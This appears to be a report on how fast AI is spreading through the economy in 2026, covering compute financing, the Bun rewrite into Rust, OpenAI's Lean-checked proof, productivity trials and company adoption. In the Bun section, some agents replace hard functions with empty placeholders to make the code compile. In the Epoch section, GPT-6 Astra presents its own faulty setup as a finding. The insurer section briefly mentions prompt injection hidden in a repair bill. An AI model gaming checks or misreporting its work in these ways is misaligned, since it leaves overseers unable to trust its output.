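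Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reached a different conclusion in August after studying how Anthropic paid for its first large projects. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch found that investors still provided nearly $50 billion of debt for those projects.

In the largest loan, a company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Anthropic's rent repays them. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of the protected part and 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion. For the buildings, Google similarly promises to cover part of the losses if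 Fluidstack stops paying rent.

So investors were willing to lend to a young company for hardware that loses value quickly, as long as a richer company shared the risk. But most of these loans date from early 2026, and there were signs of strain by the autumn. Broadcom can provide $42 billion of notes to help pay Anthropic's chip rent, with the 9% interest added to the debt, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. At that rate, the debt would double in about eight years if none of it were paid down.

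Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies with no substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He runs a company that rents data centres to Anthropic, so he would benefit from weaker competitors. Anthropic's amended prospectus supports a weaker version of his claim. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier getting financing, or allow a party to end them. Nearly all of that amount is due after September 2027.

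According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. In 2026 it could pay for far more compute than anyone could deliver. A lack of financing is more likely to delay the smaller companies that have promised to build for Anthropic, and the effects would appear mostly from late 2027.

### Local votes and spare chips

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, by CNBC's count. Capital B, a news organisation, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. E&E News' *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* reported in July that local opposition to the Kentucky project had also attracted attention in Washington.

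The votes probably won't have much effect on the capacity due in 2027, most of which already has a site. They matter more for later projects. A developer turned away by one town can try another, but it may have to start again with permits and the power connection, and sites with spare power are already scarce. Anthropic has promised to cover any rise in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause, which it can afford to do, but this doesn't address complaints about water or noise.

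A surplus of chips would increase the compute available to Anthropic faster than any new building would. Falling rents would be the best early sign of a surplus, because an owner with idle chips has a strong reason to cut its price. Rents rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch, and Anthropic was still paying a large premium for short-term compute in the summer. A surplus in late autumn would therefore be a sharp reversal.

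The long lead times that prolong a shortage can also produce a glut. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, less than the $6.8 billion increase in the second. Companies that ordered capacity during the spring rush will receive much of it in 2027 and 2028, whether or not demand still justifies it.

Some chips can sit unused while developers are short of others. The spare chips may be older ones with too little memory for the largest models, or a building may have only a few thousand when a developer wants a hundred thousand connected together. Lower chip rents would help small companies running open-weight models almost at once. Anthropic would benefit mainly when its short-term contracts came up for renewal, and it would still owe the minimum payments on its long-term ones.

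### What more capable AI could speed up

The easiest gains are in paperwork and planning. A model can draft a permit application, check a building design against the rules, or run the calculations that a utility uses to study a new connection. Utilities often have long queues for these studies, including some applications for projects that developers will never build. Better software could shorten the queue a good deal if regulators let utilities rely on it.

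Better planning could also find more sites like Hawesville, or places where a data centre could connect early if it agreed to cut its power use on the few days when the grid is full. This could save years on a single project even if electrical transformers still took as long to manufacture. Such places are limited, though, and developers are already searching for them.

Manufacturing is harder to speed up. AI can help design chips and reduce the share that factories discard, so the same plant produces more usable chips. But a wafer must still pass through the machines one step after another, and faster design doesn't help a customer whose order is waiting for memory. Making more transformers and turbines requires more factories, machines and trained workers. Capable robots could eventually do much of this work, but they would have to be built first.

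Other delays exist because people want time to object, inspect or decide. A model could write a town's environmental review in an hour, but the town could still hold its hearing next month and vote no. Governments can shorten these procedures, and one that thought it was in a race might. The November results suggest that many American voters would rather lengthen them.

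## A software rewrite and a mathematical proof: work that a computer can check

Adding chips and buildings takes years, but some projects need only a small share of the chips already running. In May 2026, one engineer supervising copies of Claude translated about 535,000 lines of a program called Bun into another programming language in 11 days. In October, OpenAI published a proof of a 35-year-old conjecture eight days after its models found the proof. Both projects went quickly largely because a computer could check the work.

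### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

Bun is a toolkit for running and testing programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release each piece of memory when the program has finished with it. If they forget, the program gradually uses up the computer's memory, and if they release the same piece twice, the program can crash. Bun kept having such bugs. Rust is another language, and its compiler (the program that turns code into a form a computer can run) rejects many of these mistakes before they reach users.

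*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that the rewrite would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime. Sumner would never have approved that, so the realistic alternative was to stay with Zig. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and for much of the rewrite he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company had not yet released.

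Bun already had automatic tests, each of which runs part of the program and compares the result with the correct one. The team had written them in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same tests worked on the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system there were 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. An agent could therefore find out for itself whether a change had broken something. The 11 days don't include the years of work that went into those tests.

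Sumner first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Bun's Zig code into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude were working at once. One agent translated a file, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

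The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, and none of the resulting code worked. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and cleared in roughly 12 hours. Within two days of the first run on Bun's test servers, they had cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23. On 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the Rust code into Bun's main version.

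About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began to interfere with each other's unsaved changes. Later, when Sumner asked them to make everything compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty placeholders. The machine also ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Sumner usually responded to these problems by changing the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself. For example, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

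The rewrite passed every test but still introduced faults. By July the team knew of 19 and had fixed them all. In one case an agent had left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently none of the tests did.

### From finished code to users

Anthropic started using the Rust version in Claude Code on 17 June, five weeks after the merge. Prisma, which makes database software, also put a pre-release version into production. Most users waited for the first stable release, which Bun (2026) published on 20 August, 98 days after the merge.

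The project took 109 days from the start of the rewrite to the stable release, and the rewrite itself took about a tenth of that. If Claude had finished it instantly, users would still have waited 98 days. During that time, Bun's team went through 11 rounds of automated security review and set up a system that continuously tests the program with unusual inputs. People reviewed the resulting fixes. Some of the wait was due to other work, since Bun's release notes also list many new features and fixes for over 2,900 issues.

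Sumner put the cost of the AI before the merge at about $165,000. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, objected that this left out the test servers, the employees' time and everything after the merge. He suggested a total approaching $800,000, assuming that the team had kept spending $10,000 a day. That assumption is a guess, but the full cost is certainly above $165,000.

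GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, moved its Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust more gradually. The runtime connects an AI model to tools and tracks what an agent is doing. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led the move and described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). The GitHub figures below come from *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) and *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

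| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size in Rust | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Method | Everything at once | One component at a time |
| Time to write the new version | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Releases during that time | One, still in Zig | 135 |
| Cost of the AI | About $165,000 before the merge | About $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one or two years |

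GitHub's rewrite took 14.5 weeks, or about 102 days, and Bun's took 109 days from the first day to a stable release. GitHub seems nine times slower if you count only the time until the code was finished, because Bun's team did much of its checking after that. GitHub checked its code as it went along, in 128 separate sets of changes according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), and its users received the new code in pieces.

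Toub estimated that he spent roughly three weeks on the work, or a fifth of the period. Teammates reviewed it and built the parts that connect the runtime to other software, so GitHub's publicity about "just one engineer" was true only in a narrow sense. The fastest way of running the new version was still optional in October.

Both companies benefited from having a working program to copy. Engineer's Codex argues that the old version acts as a specification, although agents can miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. Some rewrites allow a stricter check. In February, Willison (2026) quoted a developer of the web browser Ladybird who had moved about 25,000 lines of code to Rust in two weeks. The developer required the output of the old and new versions to match byte for byte. A team inventing a new product has nothing comparable to test against, because it is still deciding what the product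 should do.

### Eight days from a proof to its publication

The local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, is about how sharply waves can focus. Ripples from the rim of a round pond can meet in the middle and form a high peak, but the peak soon spreads out. Waves should therefore be less concentrated on average over time than at their most concentrated instant, and the conjecture is a claim about how much less.

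OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October 2026. The next day the proof was in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The company published both versions on 26 October, as it recounts in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

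A proof in Lean has to spell out every step, and each step must follow from the axioms or from something already proved. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Human referees can spend months on a long paper and still miss a gap. With Lean, OpenAI could be confident in the proof a day after finding it, and publication came seven days later.

Readers could use the results without access to the models that produced them. OpenAI had published GPT-6 Astra's ten proofs 33 days before anyone outside the company could use Astra. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a famous conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Mathematicians had expected the number to grow only slightly faster than *n*, but the model found arrangements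 where it grows faster than that.

A model's output can therefore reach the world before the model does, so the release lag is a poor measure of when a model starts to have effects. Publishing a proof is also much safer than releasing the model that found it, since a reader can't use the proof to break into a computer.

### How quickly mathematicians responded

Mathematicians took up AI quickly in 2026. The share of mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, before Astra's release. A mathematician can start with a subscription, and usually needs no permission or new equipment.

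Some of the rise may reflect more disclosure of AI use rather than more use. An acknowledgement can also cover anything from polishing the English to finding the main argument. The rise is good evidence of rapid adoption, but it doesn't establish majority use, since three-quarters of August's preprints didn't acknowledge any.

Expectations about careers changed quickly too. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, and so before the local smoothing proof.

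Worried people may have been more likely to respond, and lower expectations don't show that anyone has lost a job. Universities hire on an annual cycle, so any effect on hiring will take longer to appear than the effect on morale.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

Sumner and Toub compared the time their projects took with their own estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI. METR has tried to measure AI's effect on working time directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports its first trial, in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them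 time.

That result covers tools from early 2025. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. As before, the developers chose tasks from their own projects, described each in advance, and recorded how long it took with or without AI. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Tasks with AI took | Confidence interval |
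|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% longer |

Both follow-up intervals include zero effect. METR still thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by then and that its figures underestimate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though pay may also have been a reason, since METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

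A single task like that can make a large difference. If a developer has nine tasks that each take 4 hours by hand and 3.6 with AI, the saving is 10%. If a tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, the saving across all ten is 39%. A trial that doesn't include the tenth task will report a saving of 10%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, tried to fill in the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a 20% speedup using assumptions that deliberately favoured a large effect. METR also had trouble timing people who worked on something else while an agent was busy, so the times recorded for the tasks it did observe may be misleading too.

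In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable as of March 2026, up from 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it studied, perhaps because they knew how far the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed. An increase in value also doesn't necessarily mean that people work faster, because someone may use AI to do many small jobs they would otherwise have skipped, while each important job takes about as long as before.

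The results of the trials and the rewrites are consistent. Sumner used a newer model than METR's developers had, and he chose a job that suited it exceptionally well. The trials covered ordinary changes to mature projects, where maintainers care not only whether a change passes the tests but also whether the code is readable, fits the project's plans, and can still be repaired in three years.

### What still waits for people

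Like Sumner, METR's developers worked on computers and could mostly decide for themselves what to do. This removes a lot of delay, since nobody has to wait for a delivery or a committee. But an 11-day rewrite is possible only if a computer can also check most of the result. Otherwise, faster coding mainly gives people more code to review.

Bun had such a pile even after its rewrite. Lockwood counted 1,277 open proposals from the project's coding bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. Some of these may have been duplicates or not worth merging, but someone or something has to find that out. In a ten-month experiment with a coding agent on .NET, a large collection of software that other programs rely on, Microsoft merged 535 of the agent's 878 proposed changes. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, cites figures showing that only 70.8% of automated builds succeeded,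 a five-year low, while developers were writing more code than ever. (A build assembles a program from its code and usually runs the tests.)

Jovanović points out that GitHub avoided part of this wait by not having a person read every line. At 400 lines an hour, reading 800,000 lines would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. A company that insisted on having people read every line would lose much of the time it gained, unless it had many reviewers. GitHub and Bun relied instead on tests, AI reviewers and selective reading. That is probably reasonable for a copy of an existing program, but riskier for new software whose tests an AI has also written.

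Lean leaves mathematicians much less to check, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI listed twelve main statements for Astra's ten results, so a reader could check those instead of 249 pages. At that point, only AI agents had reviewed them.

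Lean also cannot show who deserves credit for a proof. OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down, and the proof came with a Lean check. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken up the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied this, as Scientific American reported.

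Understanding a proof takes longer than trusting it. Anyone could cite the local smoothing theorem on the day OpenAI published it, and its consequences for the other two conjectures followed at once. To use its methods on a new problem, a mathematician must first work out which ideas made the proof succeed. Models can help by explaining a proof or trying its methods elsewhere, but specialists can't absorb hundreds of results released in one day within a few weeks. Even Sumner's account of his own project appeared two months after he first promised it (Willison, 2026), several times longer than the rewrite had taken.

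## ChatGPT in companies: the work of integration

An office that drafts contracts or answers customers has nothing like Bun's automatic tests. Its staff have to find out which tasks a model does well, give it the right information and catch its mistakes, and they may have to change their jobs before the company gains much. *How Organizations Use AI*, the August 2026 study of ChatGPT in firms, is the most detailed record of companies starting this work. Three of its five researchers work for OpenAI and the other two were paid contractors, so they could use customer records that outsiders can't see.

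### After a company buys ChatGPT

ChatGPT Enterprise is the version that an organisation buys and manages centrally. The researchers studied organisations that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2026, and counted each one's weekly messages, active users and output tokens. To answer some questions, they also needed information such as job titles, which they had for only some organisations.

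| Question | Sample |
|---|---|
| How fast does use grow? | All the organisations, week by week |
| Who uses it after six months? | 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages |
| What do they use it for? | 973 organisations and 8.7 million messages, which software sorted into 60 kinds of task |
| Which companies buy it? | 417 American public companies that use it, against 11,784 with no matching account |

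Output tokens rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and roughly half the growth came from companies that were already customers in June. For every 100 tokens those companies generated in June, they generated nearly 400 in March, and newer customers added about 300.

Use accelerated in early 2026 at companies that had bought ChatGPT at different times. The researchers infer that something changed for all customers at once, because early buyers should have sped up first if use had grown mainly through staff gradually learning what the product was good for. They don't identify the change, but a better model or product is the obvious candidate. If so, the improvement reached a great many companies within months. Measuring use in tokens may exaggerate the acceleration, because a newer model may write longer answers to the same number of questions.

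Six months after companies bought ChatGPT, its use had spread well beyond technical staff. At the average company, engineers and other technical workers made up about 11% of weekly users, executives 9%, managers and directors 24%, and early-career workers only 7%. But the early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same company. More than half of all users got help with documents or technical writing in a given week. Financial tasks were more common in finance, but in every industry most messages were for similar writing, technical work and communication. This looks more like individuals speeding up parts of their existing jobs than companies reorganising around AI.

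Large companies are the first to buy ChatGPT. The median buyer had 2,934 employees and $2.3 billion in revenue, compared with medians of 424 employees and $210 million for other public companies. Even within an industry, companies in the top 5% by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely than the rest to adopt in a given year. After buying it, though, large companies use it less per employee than smaller ones do. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, since 200 enthusiasts are 20% of a company with 1,000 employees but 2% of one with 10,000.

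Buyers had also spent more on research and on administration, a category that includes management, training and internal systems. The researchers suggest that a company needs such capabilities to use AI well. But when they left out technology and research-heavy industries, the estimate for administration halved and was no longer statistically significant. The heaviest users also had higher revenue per employee, but companies that were already productive were more likely to buy ChatGPT, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT made them productive.

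The study can't show how long ChatGPT takes to reach most of a company's staff. It reports what share of users belongs to each group, but not what share of each group uses the product. The samples on workers and tasks leave out companies that were no longer active after six months. A company with no ChatGPT Enterprise account may be using Claude in every department. The researchers also had no measure of what people produced with the tokens they used.

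### Why adoption figures differ so much

The most recent official results come from the US Census Bureau, which sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) breaks them down by company size, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the overall rate. The British government interviewed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), and Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026) reports the main result. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes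 an index from Ramp, a corporate card company, based on what businesses pay for.

| Source | What counts as using AI | Share of businesses |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6% in early October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025 |
| US Census Bureau, 250 or more employees | The same | 40.7%, averaged over six surveys to October 2026 |
| British government | Use reported by telephone | 32% in early 2026, up from 16% a year before |
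| Ramp | A payment to an AI provider | More than half in September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | "Actively" using AI, according to an executive | 69% in early 2026 |

The wording of a survey question alone can nearly double the reported share of businesses that use AI. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) points out that the figure rose to about 18% when the Bureau asked instead about "any of its business functions". A bakery that used ChatGPT only to answer emails could truthfully have said no to the old question and yes to the new one. Since 19 October 2026 an executive order has required the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, which may disrupt the series again.

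Adoption figures also depend on whether a survey counts firms or their employees. In late 2025 and early 2026, 18% of American firms used AI, but those firms had 32% of the employees, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. Suppose 90 firms have 5 employees each and 10 firms have 100 each. If a fifth of the small firms and two-fifths of the large ones use AI, that is 22% of firms but 34% of employees, though most of those employees may never use it themselves.

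Ramp's index probably runs high because businesses that use modern expense software are likely to try other new software too. A business also counts if it pays for just one cheap subscription. On the other hand, the index misses free tools and AI features inside other products. The Census figures are the better guide to how many businesses use AI at all, but none of these surveys measures how much a business has changed.

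### What integration consists of

Suppose an insurer wants an agent to settle claims for damaged cars. The agent needs the customer's policy, photographs of the car, the repair bill and any earlier claims. These may be in four systems run by four departments, with the customer's name spelled two ways. A good model can match the records and read the scanned forms, which might otherwise take a team months. But somebody first has to decide which records the insurer may share with an outside AI company. Some of the knowledge won't be in any system. For example, an experienced claims handler may know which garages overcharge.

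The claims software may be decades old and hard for other programs to connect to. Programmers would normally build a connection, but a model that can use the software's ordinary screens, as a clerk does, may not need one. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this kind of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Better models are probably shortening this part of integration more than any other, especially as they can also write the connections or help replace the old software.

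Long jobs are harder for AI agents. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave agents multi-step work in live company systems, in areas such as HR and customer service, and checked whether the databases were correct at the end. Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 51%. Small error rates at each step can produce a score this low. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time, compared with about 90% for an agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time.

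Even if the agent is excellent, the insurer has to confirm that on its own claims. To be 95% confident that fewer than one claim in 100 goes wrong, it needs about 300 claims in a row without an error. The agent might process them in an afternoon, but if customers typically take six months to appeal against a wrong decision, the insurer won't know the true error rate for at least that long. It can shorten the wait by having experienced staff settle the same 300 claims separately and comparing the results. This costs money and detects only mistakes that the staff would recognise.

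The security team worries that a dishonest claimant could hide instructions to the agent in a repair bill, so it has to decide what the agent may change, how to record its actions and how to stop it. Many companies seem to have skipped this work. *AI agents are joyriding through production environments* (Wagner, 2026) reports a survey in which businesses let agents change code and live systems but couldn't trace or quickly stop them. Palo Alto Networks, which ran the survey, sells security products, so it has an interest in the result. A better model may be harder to trick, but the insurer will also want to trust it with larger payments, which makes the review more demanding.

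If an insurer's AI agent wrongly refuses a claim, the insurer is still responsible. Its lawyers have to settle what the AI supplier will cover, and its regulator may want to know how the agent reaches decisions. A good track record makes these conversations easier, but someone has to build it first. Training staff is quicker than with older software because they can give instructions in plain English, though they still need to learn when to doubt a confident answer.

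Redesigning jobs is likely to take longest. If the agent settles the simple claims, the human handlers are left with the difficult ones, and targets based on claims per day no longer suit their work. New staff used to learn on simple claims, so the insurer needs another way to train them. A model can propose a new arrangement in minutes, but managers and staff have to agree to it, and some of them will be worse off.

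### Electric motors and the case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for slow diffusion on a distinction between invention, innovation and adoption. Invention produces new AI methods and can move as fast as researchers have ideas and run experiments. Innovation turns those methods into dependable products, and it is slower because developers discover many failures only when customers use the product. Adoption, in which people and organisations take up the product, is limited by how fast they can change their habits, rules and jobs, so faster invention does little to speed it up.

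Their main precedent is the electric motor. The economist Paul David told its history in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison's companies opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't reach half until about 1920. Productivity growth in manufacturing accelerated only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened. David found that the spread of motors could statistically account for about half of that acceleration.

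In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and placed machines where the shafts could reach them. Many early users of electricity replaced the steam engine with a big motor and changed nothing else, which saved some fuel. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then use single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. These changes often required a new factory, and few owners wanted one while the old one still made money.

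By the simplest measure, AI is spreading much faster than electric power did. The share of American businesses using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points in just under eleven months. It would pass half in late 2029 if it kept adding points at that pace, or in mid-2028 if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. Either date would be within seven years of ChatGPT's launch, while electric power took nearly forty years to reach half. But the comparison favors AI, because the Census Bureau counts a business if it used AI at all in the past two weeks, while David measured how much of the factories' machinery ran on electricity.

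The comparison also understates AI's advantage, because a model can help with its own integration, whereas a motor couldn't help anyone design a new factory. The simultaneous jump in ChatGPT use in early 2026 is hard to reconcile with a strict separation between invention and adoption. Customers seem to have responded to something within months, without first rebuilding their companies.

### The productivity J-curve

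The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson coined the term "productivity J-curve" for the dip in productivity that can come before the gains. For example, suppose a company has 100 workers who produce 100 units of output a year. In the first year of its AI project, ten of them stop their normal work to clean up data, write procedures and train colleagues. AI makes the other 90 workers 5% more productive, but the company's output still falls to 94.5 units.

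| Year | Workers producing output | Gain from AI | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | None | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 5% | 94.5 |
| 2 | 90 | 10% | 99 |
| 3 | 100 | 20% | 120 |

Measured productivity falls by 5.5% in the first year and is still below its starting point in the second, even though AI is helping throughout. The ten workers are creating something of value, but national statistics mostly don't count a better procedure as an investment, so their effort looks wasted. In the third year the error reverses, because output jumps by 21% and the statistics attribute none of the gain to the two years of work that made it possible.

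The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for weak early figures, but people can use it to excuse any disappointment, because a company that is wasting money on AI also shows costs and no gains. To tell the two cases apart, economists would have to see whether companies that reorganised early go on to outperform similar companies that didn't, and by how much.

### AI as a remote worker

A company can give a new remote employee a laptop and some passwords without rebuilding its software, and the employee learns the rest by reading, watching and asking. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI would become a similar "drop-in remote worker" and would take companies far less work to integrate than a chatbot. Adoption could then jump, since many companies would still be struggling to integrate earlier, weaker models when the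 remote worker arrived.

An AI worker could also do much of the remaining integration by tracing where the data is, writing the missing connections and drafting the documents for the security review. It would have to learn how a company works only once, because the company could then run a thousand copies of the trained agent, whereas three months of a person learning the job produces one trained employee. The insurer's managers would still have to approve all this and answer for the results, but they do the same for human recruits, and it usually takes weeks rather than decades.

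Freelance work is a good place to look for early signs of automation because it needs almost no integration. A client hands over a brief and judges what comes back. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects in fields including architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A client would still have reason to reject its work on about five projects in six.

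### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI has tested the remote-worker idea on its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave agents tasks from his job, and they failed all of them. Epoch then compiled a larger set of tasks its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People scored the results against a list of what Epoch would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

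*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a large difference that an employer would have missed by comparing their scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks, where the two roughly tie.

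Many of the failures came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models under test too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented this as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 put too much into its graphics despite having plenty of Epoch's to use as examples. In November, models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes it risky to let a model do the checking. The best result came from a data centre analysis, in which two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

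Epoch should be one of the easiest places for AI to do office work, because its staff know the models well, they work on computers, and their mistakes are unlikely to injure anyone. If the models fall short even there, slow institutions can't be the whole reason why AI hasn't taken over more office work. AI can't yet simply replace a remote worker. But a better model would remove delays caused by the model's own poor judgement, which counts against the view that diffusion will take decades however much the models improve.

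Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the trial because Fable 5.1, which was at most a few months old, usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

Hong and colleagues think this threshold helps explain why economic effects lag behind benchmark scores. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours. If a model drafts it and the employee spends two hours checking the draft and four repairing it, the company saves four hours. Once the drafts are good enough to use unchecked, it saves all ten. Raising the score from 65% to 82% may therefore save only a little more time, while gaining the last few points may save much more. Those points may also be the hardest to gain, since models tend to pick up the easy items on the list first.

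### What shows in the economy so far

AI has clearly raised spending, but its effect on productivity is much harder to find. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to separate the two. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of the extra went on imports. Furman estimates that the building boom has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the rise in share prices that came with it. This increase comes from demand, and building anything else on the same scale would have had a similar effect.

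Furman does believe AI is starting to make the economy more productive. He writes that "if you squint, you can see signs of it", but calls them "debatable and not large". Economists at the Federal Reserve reached much the same conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think most of the improvement began too early for generative AI to have caused it. They also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

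Company surveys are consistent with this. In the Census survey that Tabarrok discusses, 95.7% of businesses said AI hadn't changed how many people they employed over the previous six months. The rest were split almost evenly between adding and cutting staff. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if it doubled what they got done in that time, the gain would be less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

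The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Economists could still be arguing in 2028 about the evidence for a gain that small. But the executives gave their forecasts by March 2026, and the Federal Reserve economists finished most of their analysis in June, so neither group had seen what companies would do with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Furman wrote in November, two months after Astra's release, too soon for many companies to have integrated it.

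## Hurricane forecasts and driverless cars: proving a system in the physical world

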